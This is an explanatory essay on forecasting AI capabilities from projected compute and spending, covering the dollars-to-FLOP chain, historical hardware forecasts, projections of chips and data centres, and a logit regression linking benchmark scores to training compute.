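# Forecasting AI capabilities from projected compute and investment

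## What it means to forecast capability from compute and spending

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. Some instead project an input, such as how much money companies will spend or how much computing power they will buy, and then apply a model of how capability depends on that input. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, call these methods compute-centric models ("compute" means computing resources). In early 2026 they found that the central estimates from such models for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) were in the 2030s.

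All of these forecasts follow the same chain. Money buys chips, and running the chips for some length of time supplies compute. Compute and algorithms together produce a trained model, which evaluators score on some measure of capability. A forecaster can start from the money or from the compute, but has to estimate every remaining step to reach the score.

### The chain and its units

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip performs one FLOP when it adds or multiplies two numbers. A model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

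Converting dollars to FLOP takes a few more numbers. In an invented example with round figures, $300 million buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, the training run achieves 40% of that speed, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Multiplying 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 gives about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An error in any of these factors carries through to the result. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this type of calculation to convert OpenAI's spending into FLOP, and they acknowledge guessing the chips, the prices and the share of peak speed. They counted *R&D compute*, which includes experiments as well as training but excludes the compute that serves users.

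Algorithms also improve. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If researchers can match last year's score with a third of last year's compute, efficiency has tripled. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the factor by which efficiency has grown since some base year. The run above, with algorithms three times as efficient as in the base year, counts as about 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Forecasters can't measure effective compute directly, because they have to infer that factor from how past models performed.

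Because these quantities grow by multiplication, forecasters plot them on logarithmic scales, where each factor of ten (an *order of magnitude*) takes up the same distance and steady percentage growth makes a straight line. Quadrupling every year is growth of about 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, twice the rate of doubling every year (0.30). Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so if training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude a year.

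The last piece is the *link function*, the equation that turns a level of input into a level of capability. Whitfill and colleagues write theirs as Y = F(AC), where C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier and Y is their measure of capability, the length of task an AI system can complete.

### Three claims about one score

Suppose that the best model today scores 50 on some benchmark, and that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points:

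score = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(effective compute ÷ today's effective compute)

Suppose also that training compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Then the score has been rising by about 10.8 points a year. Here are three things a forecaster might claim.

- **Unconditional:** "The best model will score 82 in three years."
- **Conditional:** "If training compute grows fourfold a year, and algorithms keep their pace, the best model will score 82 in three years."
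- **Two-stage:** "Training compute will grow fourfold a year, and so the best model will score 82 in three years."

The two-stage forecast ends in the same unqualified claim as the unconditional one, but its author has shown the reasons, so other people can check each one separately.

Suppose instead that investors lose confidence and training compute only doubles each year. Effective compute then grows by 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, and the score after three years is 73. The unconditional and two-stage forecasts both miss by nine points. The conditional forecast does not miss, because it applied only if compute grew fourfold a year, which did not happen. We can still test the link function by entering the actual growth in compute. The function gives 73, so the link was correct and the whole error in the other two forecasts came from the projection of compute.

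Forecasters have names for these two runs. An *ex ante* forecast uses only the inputs projected at the time. Gass and Harris (2001), in *Ex ante forecasts*, define it as a forecast made without any knowledge of the period in question. An *ex post* forecast, in the sense that matters here, reruns the same model with the inputs that actually occurred. (Usage varies: the glossary entry IBF's *Ex Post Forecast* covers any forecast of a period whose outcome is already known, and gives its purpose as testing how well a model forecasts.) The toy example shows why it pays to run both:

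| What happened | Yearly growth of training compute | Points per tenfold of effective compute | Actual score | Ex ante forecast | Ex post forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment slowed | 2× | 10 | 73 | 82 | 73 |
| The link was weaker than assumed | 4× | 7 | 73 | 82 | 82 |
| Both stages were wrong and the errors cancelled | 10× | 7.3 | 82 | 82 | 94 |

Slower investment than forecast and a weaker link between compute and capability each lead to the same disappointing score of 73, and you can't tell from the score alone which one occurred. When errors in the two cancel, the ex ante forecast looks perfect, and the forecaster has reason to trust a model that is wrong about both.

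A conditional forecast is safer to publish than an unconditional one, partly because it makes a weaker claim. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, warns that each scenario-based forecast may have a low probability of occurring. A forecast of what happens *if* compute grows fourfold a year gives no information about whether it will. An unconditional forecast also requires probabilities for the input paths. With a 60% chance of quadrupling and a 40% chance of doubling, the expected score in the toy example is 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 73, or about 78.

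A conditional forecast must also specify what happens to the other variables. The score of 73 above assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of investment. But researchers need compute to test their ideas. If halving the growth of compute (on the logarithmic scale) also halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the score rises by only 5.4 points a year and reaches 66, seven points lower, even though the toy example's link function is unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues also assume in their forecast that algorithmic progress depends on compute. The issue is an old one in econometrics. *Analysing differences between scenarios* (Hendry and Pretis, 2023) argues that with several explanatory variables, what one can infer from comparing scenarios depends on how those variables relate to each other and on whether the relationships still hold after the intervention.

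### Why forecasters condition on inputs

This method requires many steps. Extending a line through past scores requires none of them, and in the toy example it gives the same result, 82, as long as nothing changes.

The trend line has no term for investment. It rises by 10.8 points a year whether investment doubles or collapses, so it cannot be used to predict what happens if investment slows. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives this as one reason for going beyond a plain trend. The group expects that compute, labour and data will not keep growing at the same rates forever, and lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy among the possible limits. Accounting for a slowdown can change a forecast by years. When Whitfill and colleagues put a projected slowdown in OpenAI's compute into their model, the date at which AI systems complete month-long tasks half of the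 time moved from 2029 to 2033, though they describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

When compute and algorithms both grow at constant rates, past data cannot show how much of the progress came from compute. A forecaster who credits all of it to compute and one who credits none of it to compute will fit the past equally well and agree about next year. Their forecasts differ only when growth changes, which is when people want a forecast. Conditioning on inputs does not settle the dispute, but it forces each forecaster to state how much progress they attribute to compute.

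Another attraction of inputs is that some are visible in advance, because companies order chips, approve budgets and start construction well before anyone trains a model on the result. Benchmark scores have no comparable record of advance commitments. Whitfill and colleagues could use OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which had reached the press. In a blog post, Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, extended his chart of the fastest supercomputers with two that engineers had already partly built. He noted that performance estimates made close to delivery had been reasonably accurate in the past. He also included a machine for 2019 that IBM was still discussing, but showed it in grey, as speculation. It seems right to weight such evidence by how far the plans have progressed, with a half-finished building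 counting for more than a budget, and a budget for more than an ambition.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that inputs have predictive value, because compute trends follow from the economics of hardware and investors are betting their own money. They want forecasts to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines shift under different investment or diplomatic scenarios, because a decision-maker who is told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any action would change that chance. However, they have reservations about both stages, because developers keep many of the key inputs secret and a given level of input does not determine a unique level of capability.

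Investors watch what AI can do and spend accordingly, but the toy example also treats investment as independent of AI's capabilities.

### The first hardware-based dates

The method dates from about 1974, when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together enough chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His forecast was conditional on an effort of that scale, which never came. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) until around 1990, even as the cost of such a machine fell from a million dollars to tens of thousands. Falling hardware prices gave researchers cheaper computers but no extra compute for AI, which is why spending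 needs to be a separate step in the forecasting chain.

Moravec gave a more careful version in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with something close to a link function from his own field, robotics. A robot could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow complex grey patches with 10 MIPS, and follow a road with 100 MIPS. He based the human end of the scale on the retina, which performs about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

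The date then depended on the budget. Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers would be powerful enough within a decade, but that nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He therefore based his forecast on when the price would fall to $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The choice of budget may also explain why people quote such different dates for him. AI Futures Project credits him with a 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. Those dates differ because of the budget, and both use the same estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec's own account of his 1980s calculation mentions only a $10,000 machine, by about 2020 or 2030.

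In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) instead counted connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy it by around 2023, well inside Moravec's window. The dates can be this close because they depend on the logarithm of the brain estimate. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a 200-fold increase takes less than eight years, and Kurzweil also expected the doubling itself to speed up. He pointed out that even large errors in the brain estimate would therefore shift his dates by relatively few years. This holds only while the growth lasts, and with a doubling every two years, the same increase takes about fifteen years. Kurzweil has long given 2029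 as the date for human-level AI itself, later than his hardware date, because he considered sufficient hardware a necessary condition and the software still had to be developed.

Legg extrapolated the speed of the fastest supercomputers rather than the price of cheap computers, projecting 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036.

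Critics disputed the link between compute and capability from the start. Moravec's own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In a discussion of Moravec's article hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked *whose* hardware was supposed to drive progress. If it was the median researcher's computer, he observed, then one could speed up the field by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. His question is still a problem for anyone who treats compute as the only input. AI Futures Project nonetheless judges that these early forecasts have a surprisingly good track record compared with what contemporaries would probably have predicted. That is some evidence for watching hardware, but weaker evidence for the link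 itself, because human-level AI had not yet arrived and the group was comparing old dates with newer forecasts.

Later forecasters replaced the speed of a brain with the compute needed to *train* a comparable system, as in the biological anchors report of 2020, or with trends in measured performance. Whichever link they choose, the value of the forecast depends on how well anyone can project spending, chips and compute, and on how well the link function holds, especially at levels of compute that nobody has yet reached. When both are uncertain, it also depends on whether their errors add up or mask each other.

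## Projecting spending, chips and training compute

Projections of training compute rest on an accounting identity:

training compute = spending on compute × FLOP per dollar × share of those FLOP that goes to one training run

This is true by definition, so forecasters can only disagree about what numbers to put in. The identity also has a hardware form, which is the one behind the earlier example with 10,000 chips:

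training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × length of the run

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, 40% in that example. A rental price connects the two forms. One chip performs (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) FLOP in an hour, and dividing that by the hourly price gives FLOP per dollar.

### From dollars to FLOP with current figures

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, and much of the data in this area comes from it.) To convert the $50 billion into FLOP, we need a chip, a price and a utilisation rate. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Suppose it rents for $2 an hour and achieves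 30% of its peak. Both numbers fall within the ranges that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used for a close relative of the H100. Then each dollar buys

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 3,600 ÷ 2 ≈ 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP

and $50 billion buys about 2.7 × 10^28. Only part of that goes into any one model. If half of the money goes to R&D, a tenth of that half pays for final training runs (roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2024), and a single model takes all of it, the run costs $2.5 billion and uses about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. For comparison, the largest training run on public record is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

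I wouldn't rely on the second digit of that answer, or fully on the first. Denain and Wu allow for prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation from 15% to 35% for ordinary training. Across those ranges, FLOP per dollar varies by a factor of almost five. OpenAI also has many newer chips that do more computation per dollar, but rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026.

The hardware calculation gives a result three times as large as the dollar calculation. A blog post, *Slowdown After 2028*, counts 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, with a combined peak of about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 105 days. This is what OpenAI could do if it used the whole site to train one model for that long, whereas the dollar calculation assumes that it divides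 its budget as it did in 2024.

### Extending the growth rate

The simplest projection extends the past growth of training compute. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI study commissioned by Google DeepMind, reports that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, and assumes by default that this will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. The largest models of 2030 would then take about 10^29 FLOP to train, around 1,000 times as much as the largest models at the time of the study. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This uncertainty compounds, so over five years compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the low end of the interval and nearly 7,800-fold at the high end.

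The case for this method is that the trend has persisted. It continued through the arrival of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Epoch AI says that extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

However, the growth rate of training compute is the product of the growth rates of several factors, and some of those factors, such as the length of training runs, are nearing their limits. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But developers have economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, because a rival who starts later gets better chips and algorithms and may finish with a better model. If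 the trend continues, runs will reach nine months by around 2027. If they stop lengthening then and the other factors keep growing at the same rate, growth in training compute will fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

The share of the world's chips that one run can occupy is also limited. In *AI in 2030*, the installed stock of leading AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as frontier training compute. This is sustainable for now because a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of installed capacity during training. But at those rates, a single run would need every AI chip in the world within five to seven years. Extending the past trend in training compute in a straight line therefore implicitly assumes that spending will speed up as the other factors reach their limits.

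### Counting chips through the supply chain

A forecaster can instead start from chip factories. Dean (2025) did this in *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He measured the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing speed, and worked forward in steps.

Dean first projected the speed of the average chip relative to its area by extending Epoch's historical trend of 1.35 times a year, which he checked against what Nvidia had reported or was rumoured to be planning. He then projected the quantity of chips by looking at three stages of production. He argued that making the silicon wafers would not be the constraint before 2028, because AI chips took at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, in 2023. The constraints were advanced packaging, which joins a chip's logic to its memory,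 and high-bandwidth memory. He expected capacity in both to double each year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because the newer designs are harder to make, and settled on growth of 1.65 times a year in the number of chips.

Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives growth of about 2.25 times a year, which would take the global stock from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow about 1.5 times a year, so its compute would grow 3.4 times a year. He assumed it would put 40% of its compute into training runs until 2027, and less after that. From this he projected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP finishing in February 2026 and one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP finishing in March 2027.

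I like that this method's errors can be traced to particular estimates. Someone who thinks Dean was wrong about memory can change that number and leave the rest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later supported him on this point, finding that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not logic chips, were the bottlenecks in 2025. Dean was less confident about the later steps, calling his production and distribution estimates informed forecasts and his estimate of how a company divides its compute a best guess. A forecast of training compute needs all of these estimates. The method also works only as far ahead as the factories' plans are visible. Beyond 2027, Dean expected wafers to become the constraint and growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25 times a year.

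### Taking companies at their word

A forecaster can adopt the plans of the companies that buy the compute, as Whitfill and colleagues did with OpenAI's.

OpenAI says the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double digits". If that means 12 gigawatts, Epoch AI calculates, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than in 2024 and 2025, when it tripled each year. Computing power would grow faster than capacity because each generation of chips does more computation per watt, and it roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

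This method assumes that the company will find the money and that its suppliers will deliver. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front, so going from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts would require about $380 billion, mostly from OpenAI's partners. Some plans never come close to being funded. In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

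Even when companies spend as much as they planned, forecasters should convert only the part that goes to AI servers into FLOP. In early 2025, Dean added up the spending that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had announced for that year. The total was $320 billion, of which he expected about $183 billion to go to AI servers, based on each company's share in 2024 and an allowance for the shift towards AI.

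### Looking for the first binding limit

The remaining approach is to forecast what would stop growth, and when. It assumes that the scarcest input limits growth, so the forecaster estimates a ceiling for each input separately and takes the lowest. Epoch did this in a 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, and *AI in 2030* revisits the possible constraints.

Training sets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and developers could use up all public human-written text before 2030. Epoch AI expects them to turn to images, video and especially synthetic data, which AI models generate. Electrical power is harder to replace. If the trend continues, the largest training run would draw about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants produce, and Epoch acknowledges that supplying more than a few gigawatts may be logistically impossible by then. But it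 thinks developers can get around this by spreading a run across several sites and adding their own solar power, batteries or gas generators. Chips and the communication delays between them don't clearly stop the trend before 2030 either. That leaves investment as the study's main uncertainty.

Edelman and Ho argue in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that larger projects take longer, and that investors want to see how one round pays off before they fund the next. A lab that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it immediately. Buying chips worth up to $1 billion takes about half a year, a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and at $300 billion the industry may need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. They start from OpenAI's stock of compute, worth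 over $15 billion and growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. Extending that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but with the longer lead times it arrives around 2035. The delay is about five years because delays accumulate from one round to the next. Adding just one year for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years, since $1 trillion is less than 100 times $15 billion.

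I find the mechanism convincing but the size of the effect much less so. Edelman and Ho allow that the added wait may be as short as four months per tenfold increase, and they note that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. The slowdown had not shown up in the leading labs' budgets by the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling, both faster than the 2.2-fold annual growth from which Edelman and Ho projected a slowdown. Across the industry, however, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, with some hints of further slowing that are not statistically significant.

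The labs' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. From then on, the labs could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world more than doubled its capital spending on AI every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, so Epoch thinks such increases are feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. According to *The finances of AI*, the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But companies can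 borrow, and Epoch's study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### Projecting the whole population of models

The projections so far are for the largest training run. Regulators often care about how many models will cross a compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. To forecast that number, a forecaster has to project investment together with its distribution across models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does this with six inputs.

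Three of the inputs determine the compute of each year's largest training run: the cost of its hardware, the hardware's price-performance (FLOP per second per dollar), and the length of the run. Hardware cost has historically grown by a factor of about 3 a year. Epoch expects price-performance to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year and run length by about 1.13. Together, these give growth in compute of about 4.4 times a year, close to the trend of 4.6 that Epoch uses. The other inputs determine how compute is distributed among the remaining models. Epoch takes the historical distribution of training compute, expressed as fractions of the year's largest run, and adjusts it to match a projected number of models near the top. It then draws one sample for each notable model it expects that year and counts the samples above the compute threshold.

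| Scenario, value in 2030 | Hardware for the largest run | Models within a factor of ten of the largest | Notable models a year | Total above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 310 | 528 |

Epoch's first median scenario had a $300 billion cluster in 2030. When Epoch added up the power that all the models would need, the total was unreasonably high, so it cut the cluster to $200 billion, and the one in the aggressive scenario from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Projecting only the largest run would not have revealed the problem, since even in the final median scenario, total training compute across all models is about five times that of the largest run. The median scenario is therefore a trend extrapolation that Epoch has already lowered to account for limits on power.

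By 2030 a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be ordinary, so the number of models that reach that scale depends less on investment than on how many models developers train and how evenly they spread their compute. Investment matters a great deal at 10^28 FLOP, which no model reaches until 2029 in the conservative scenario. The counts include only notable models that involve a new training run, so they omit many smaller models and all variants of existing models.

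A more basic uncertainty is how fast the hardware budget has grown. *AI in 2030* gives a growth rate of 1.9 times a year for the up-front cost of AI clusters, while this report uses 3 times a year for the largest training run. These rates measure different things, but a forecaster could easily use either one as "growth in investment", and over five years the resulting projections would differ by a factor of ten.

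### Why dollars don't map neatly onto training compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu attribute about $500 million of that, or 9.6%, to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, they also looked at two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending because of their stock market listings. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although both spent far less than OpenAI in total. None of the three companies spent most of its R&D compute budget on final training runs, though the sample is small and the error bars are wide.

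Dean had estimated a year earlier that OpenAI put 40% of its 2024 compute into training runs and only 4% into research experiments. Excluding the compute that served and monitored users, training runs made up about 60% of the remainder, compared with 10% in the estimate above. The categories don't line up exactly, because Dean counts training more broadly than final runs of released models, but the two shares still differ by a factor of six, and this share is the last term of the identity. At growth of 4.5 times a year, a factor of six equals 14 months of scaling.

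The share can also change from one model to the next. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 from earlier the same year, even though the company's total compute was growing about fourfold. Multiplying OpenAI's budget by a constant share would have wrongly projected an increase.

Part of the reason is that developers now do more of their training after the initial pass over a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Dean expected this later stage to grow from 40% of training compute in 2024 to at least 90% in 2027. It uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text and at 1% to 10% in their appendix, both well below their range for ordinary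 training. A dollar spent on reinforcement learning therefore buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on ordinary training, so a developer's training compute can stall while its training budget grows.

Inference, the running of finished models for users, competes with training for chips and reportedly uses 60% to 80% of compute. Epoch AI doesn't expect it to crowd out training, because the two can substitute for each other. Its example is a lab that spends 100 units of compute on inference and 1 on training. If ten times the training allows a tenth of the inference for the same quality of output, the lab can use 10 units for each, and its total compute falls from 101 units to 20. This is a good argument against extreme splits, but it leaves training's share uncertain by at least a factor of a few, which is how much the competing projections differ.

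Forecasters can no longer correct the share each year by measuring the training compute of new models, because developers of the leading closed models have stopped releasing the information this requires. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that it had limited data on such models beyond early 2025, and no compute estimates are public for the closed models of 2026. The growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year is therefore well supported up to 2025 but only assumed since then.

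### Successive vintages, and what has been built

A vintage is the version of a projection that was available on a given date, and the date matters a lot in this field. OpenAI's planned spending on compute through 2030 rose from about $600 billion to about $750 billion, and then to about $856 billion. That is a 43% increase in the total, but spending in 2030 itself rises by about two-thirds if each plan covers 2026 to 2030, starts from Brockman's $50 billion and grows at a constant rate. Under those assumptions, spending grows about 1.45-fold a year to $220 billion in 2030 under the first plan, and about 1.65-fold a year to $365 billion under the latest.

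Even OpenAI's latest plan is far below its recent spending trend. If OpenAI kept tripling its spending, it would use up $650 billion by the end of 2028 and spend more than the entire $856 billion in 2029 alone. Extrapolating that growth therefore gives a very different forecast for 2030 than relying on OpenAI's plans, which imply a slowdown.

Capital spending by the big technology companies has risen in a similar way. Dean's total of $320 billion for 2025 had grown to about $410 billion by the end of the year. For 2026 he projected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres worldwide. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the figure for the largest cloud companies alone at nearly $700 billion. After the first-quarter results, planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta came to about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon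 capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In July Amazon raised its figure to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), and Alphabet raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Every revision was upward, but the exact size of each increase means little because the totals don't all cover the same companies and they include spending unrelated to AI.

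This spending has yet to become compute. Axios notes that some of the 2026 money pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity. Chips also take time to install. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, close to the 18 million that Dean had projected, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Counting every chip sold as running would overstate the available compute by between a quarter and two-thirds.

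Finished data centres provide the most reliable data because outsiders can observe them. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centre at each date, and its capacity rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. This is part of a trend in which the largest centre's capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Companies also announce sites much further ahead, such as Meta's Hyperion, a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts that Edelman and Ho expected in late 2029 or 2030.

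## Estimating how capability depends on compute

To turn a projection of training compute into a forecast of capability, a forecaster needs a link function with numerical values. The toy example used a straight line that added 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Real benchmark scores can't follow that line for long, because from a score of 50 it reaches 100 after five tenfold increases and keeps rising, and it gives small models negative scores. Researchers therefore fit an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flattens towards 0% and 100%.

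### The S-shaped curve and its straight-line form

Let y be the fraction of questions that a model answers correctly, and C its training compute. The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

Here b sets how steep the curve is, and a shifts it to the left or right. A little algebra turns the curve into a straight line. The odds of a correct answer, y ÷ (1 − y), equal e^(a + b × log₁₀ C), and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

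ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀ C

The left-hand side is the *logit*, or log-odds, of the score. It is 0 at a score of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they can keep rising in a straight line while the score approaches 100%.

At any point on the curve, the score y rises at a rate of b × y × (1 − y) per tenfold increase in compute. If b is 0.79, a value from a study discussed below, that rate is about 20 percentage points at a score of 50%, but less than 4 points at 5% or 95%. A straight line fitted to mid-range scores therefore overestimates scores near the top, while one fitted to very low scores underestimates later gains.

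The flat ends of the curve also magnify small errors. Scores of 98% and 99% differ by 0.7 in log-odds, which at the same slope corresponds to almost eight times as much compute, so a few wrong entries in the answer key can look like a big difference between models. Random guessing raises the bottom of the curve to about 25% on a four-option test, so researchers often rescale scores to make chance performance count as zero.

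This approach goes back to two studies from 2024. David Owen found that training compute predicts benchmark scores moderately well, though forecasting is especially hard before scores on a benchmark start rising steeply. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto condensed many benchmark scores into a few underlying components, which rise linearly with log compute within a model family.

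### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied the logit link to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their regression has this form:

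logit of score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect raises or lowers the curve for all models released in the same period, with three periods of nine to twelve months each. The developer effect does the same for each of ten major developers and for groups of smaller ones. Any remaining difference from the curve is specific to the individual model.

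The estimate of b is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. The standard error is 0.19, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.2. At the ends of that interval, a model that starts at 50% would reach 60% or 76%.

The period effects measure algorithmic progress that all developers share. Models in the last period scored 0.69 log-odds higher than models in the first with the same compute and type of developer. Dividing by b (0.79) converts this to 0.88 orders of magnitude of compute, or a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is around 3.5 times a year. But the effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that. Two periods are a weak basis for an annual rate, and the estimate for the middle period contradicts a steady one.

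Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period they studied, scored 2.5 log-odds higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best of the first. The roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, shared algorithmic progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The remaining −1.3 arises because Llama 2 70B scored above the regression's prediction for its compute, developer and period, and GPT-4.5 scored somewhat below its own.

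This result depends partly on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, so the regression uses an outsider's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. When Mertens and colleagues dropped all models with estimates from that source, the best remaining late model was DeepSeek V3. Compute then contributed 1.5 log-odds and shared progress 0.7, so compute's contribution was about twice as large instead of four times.

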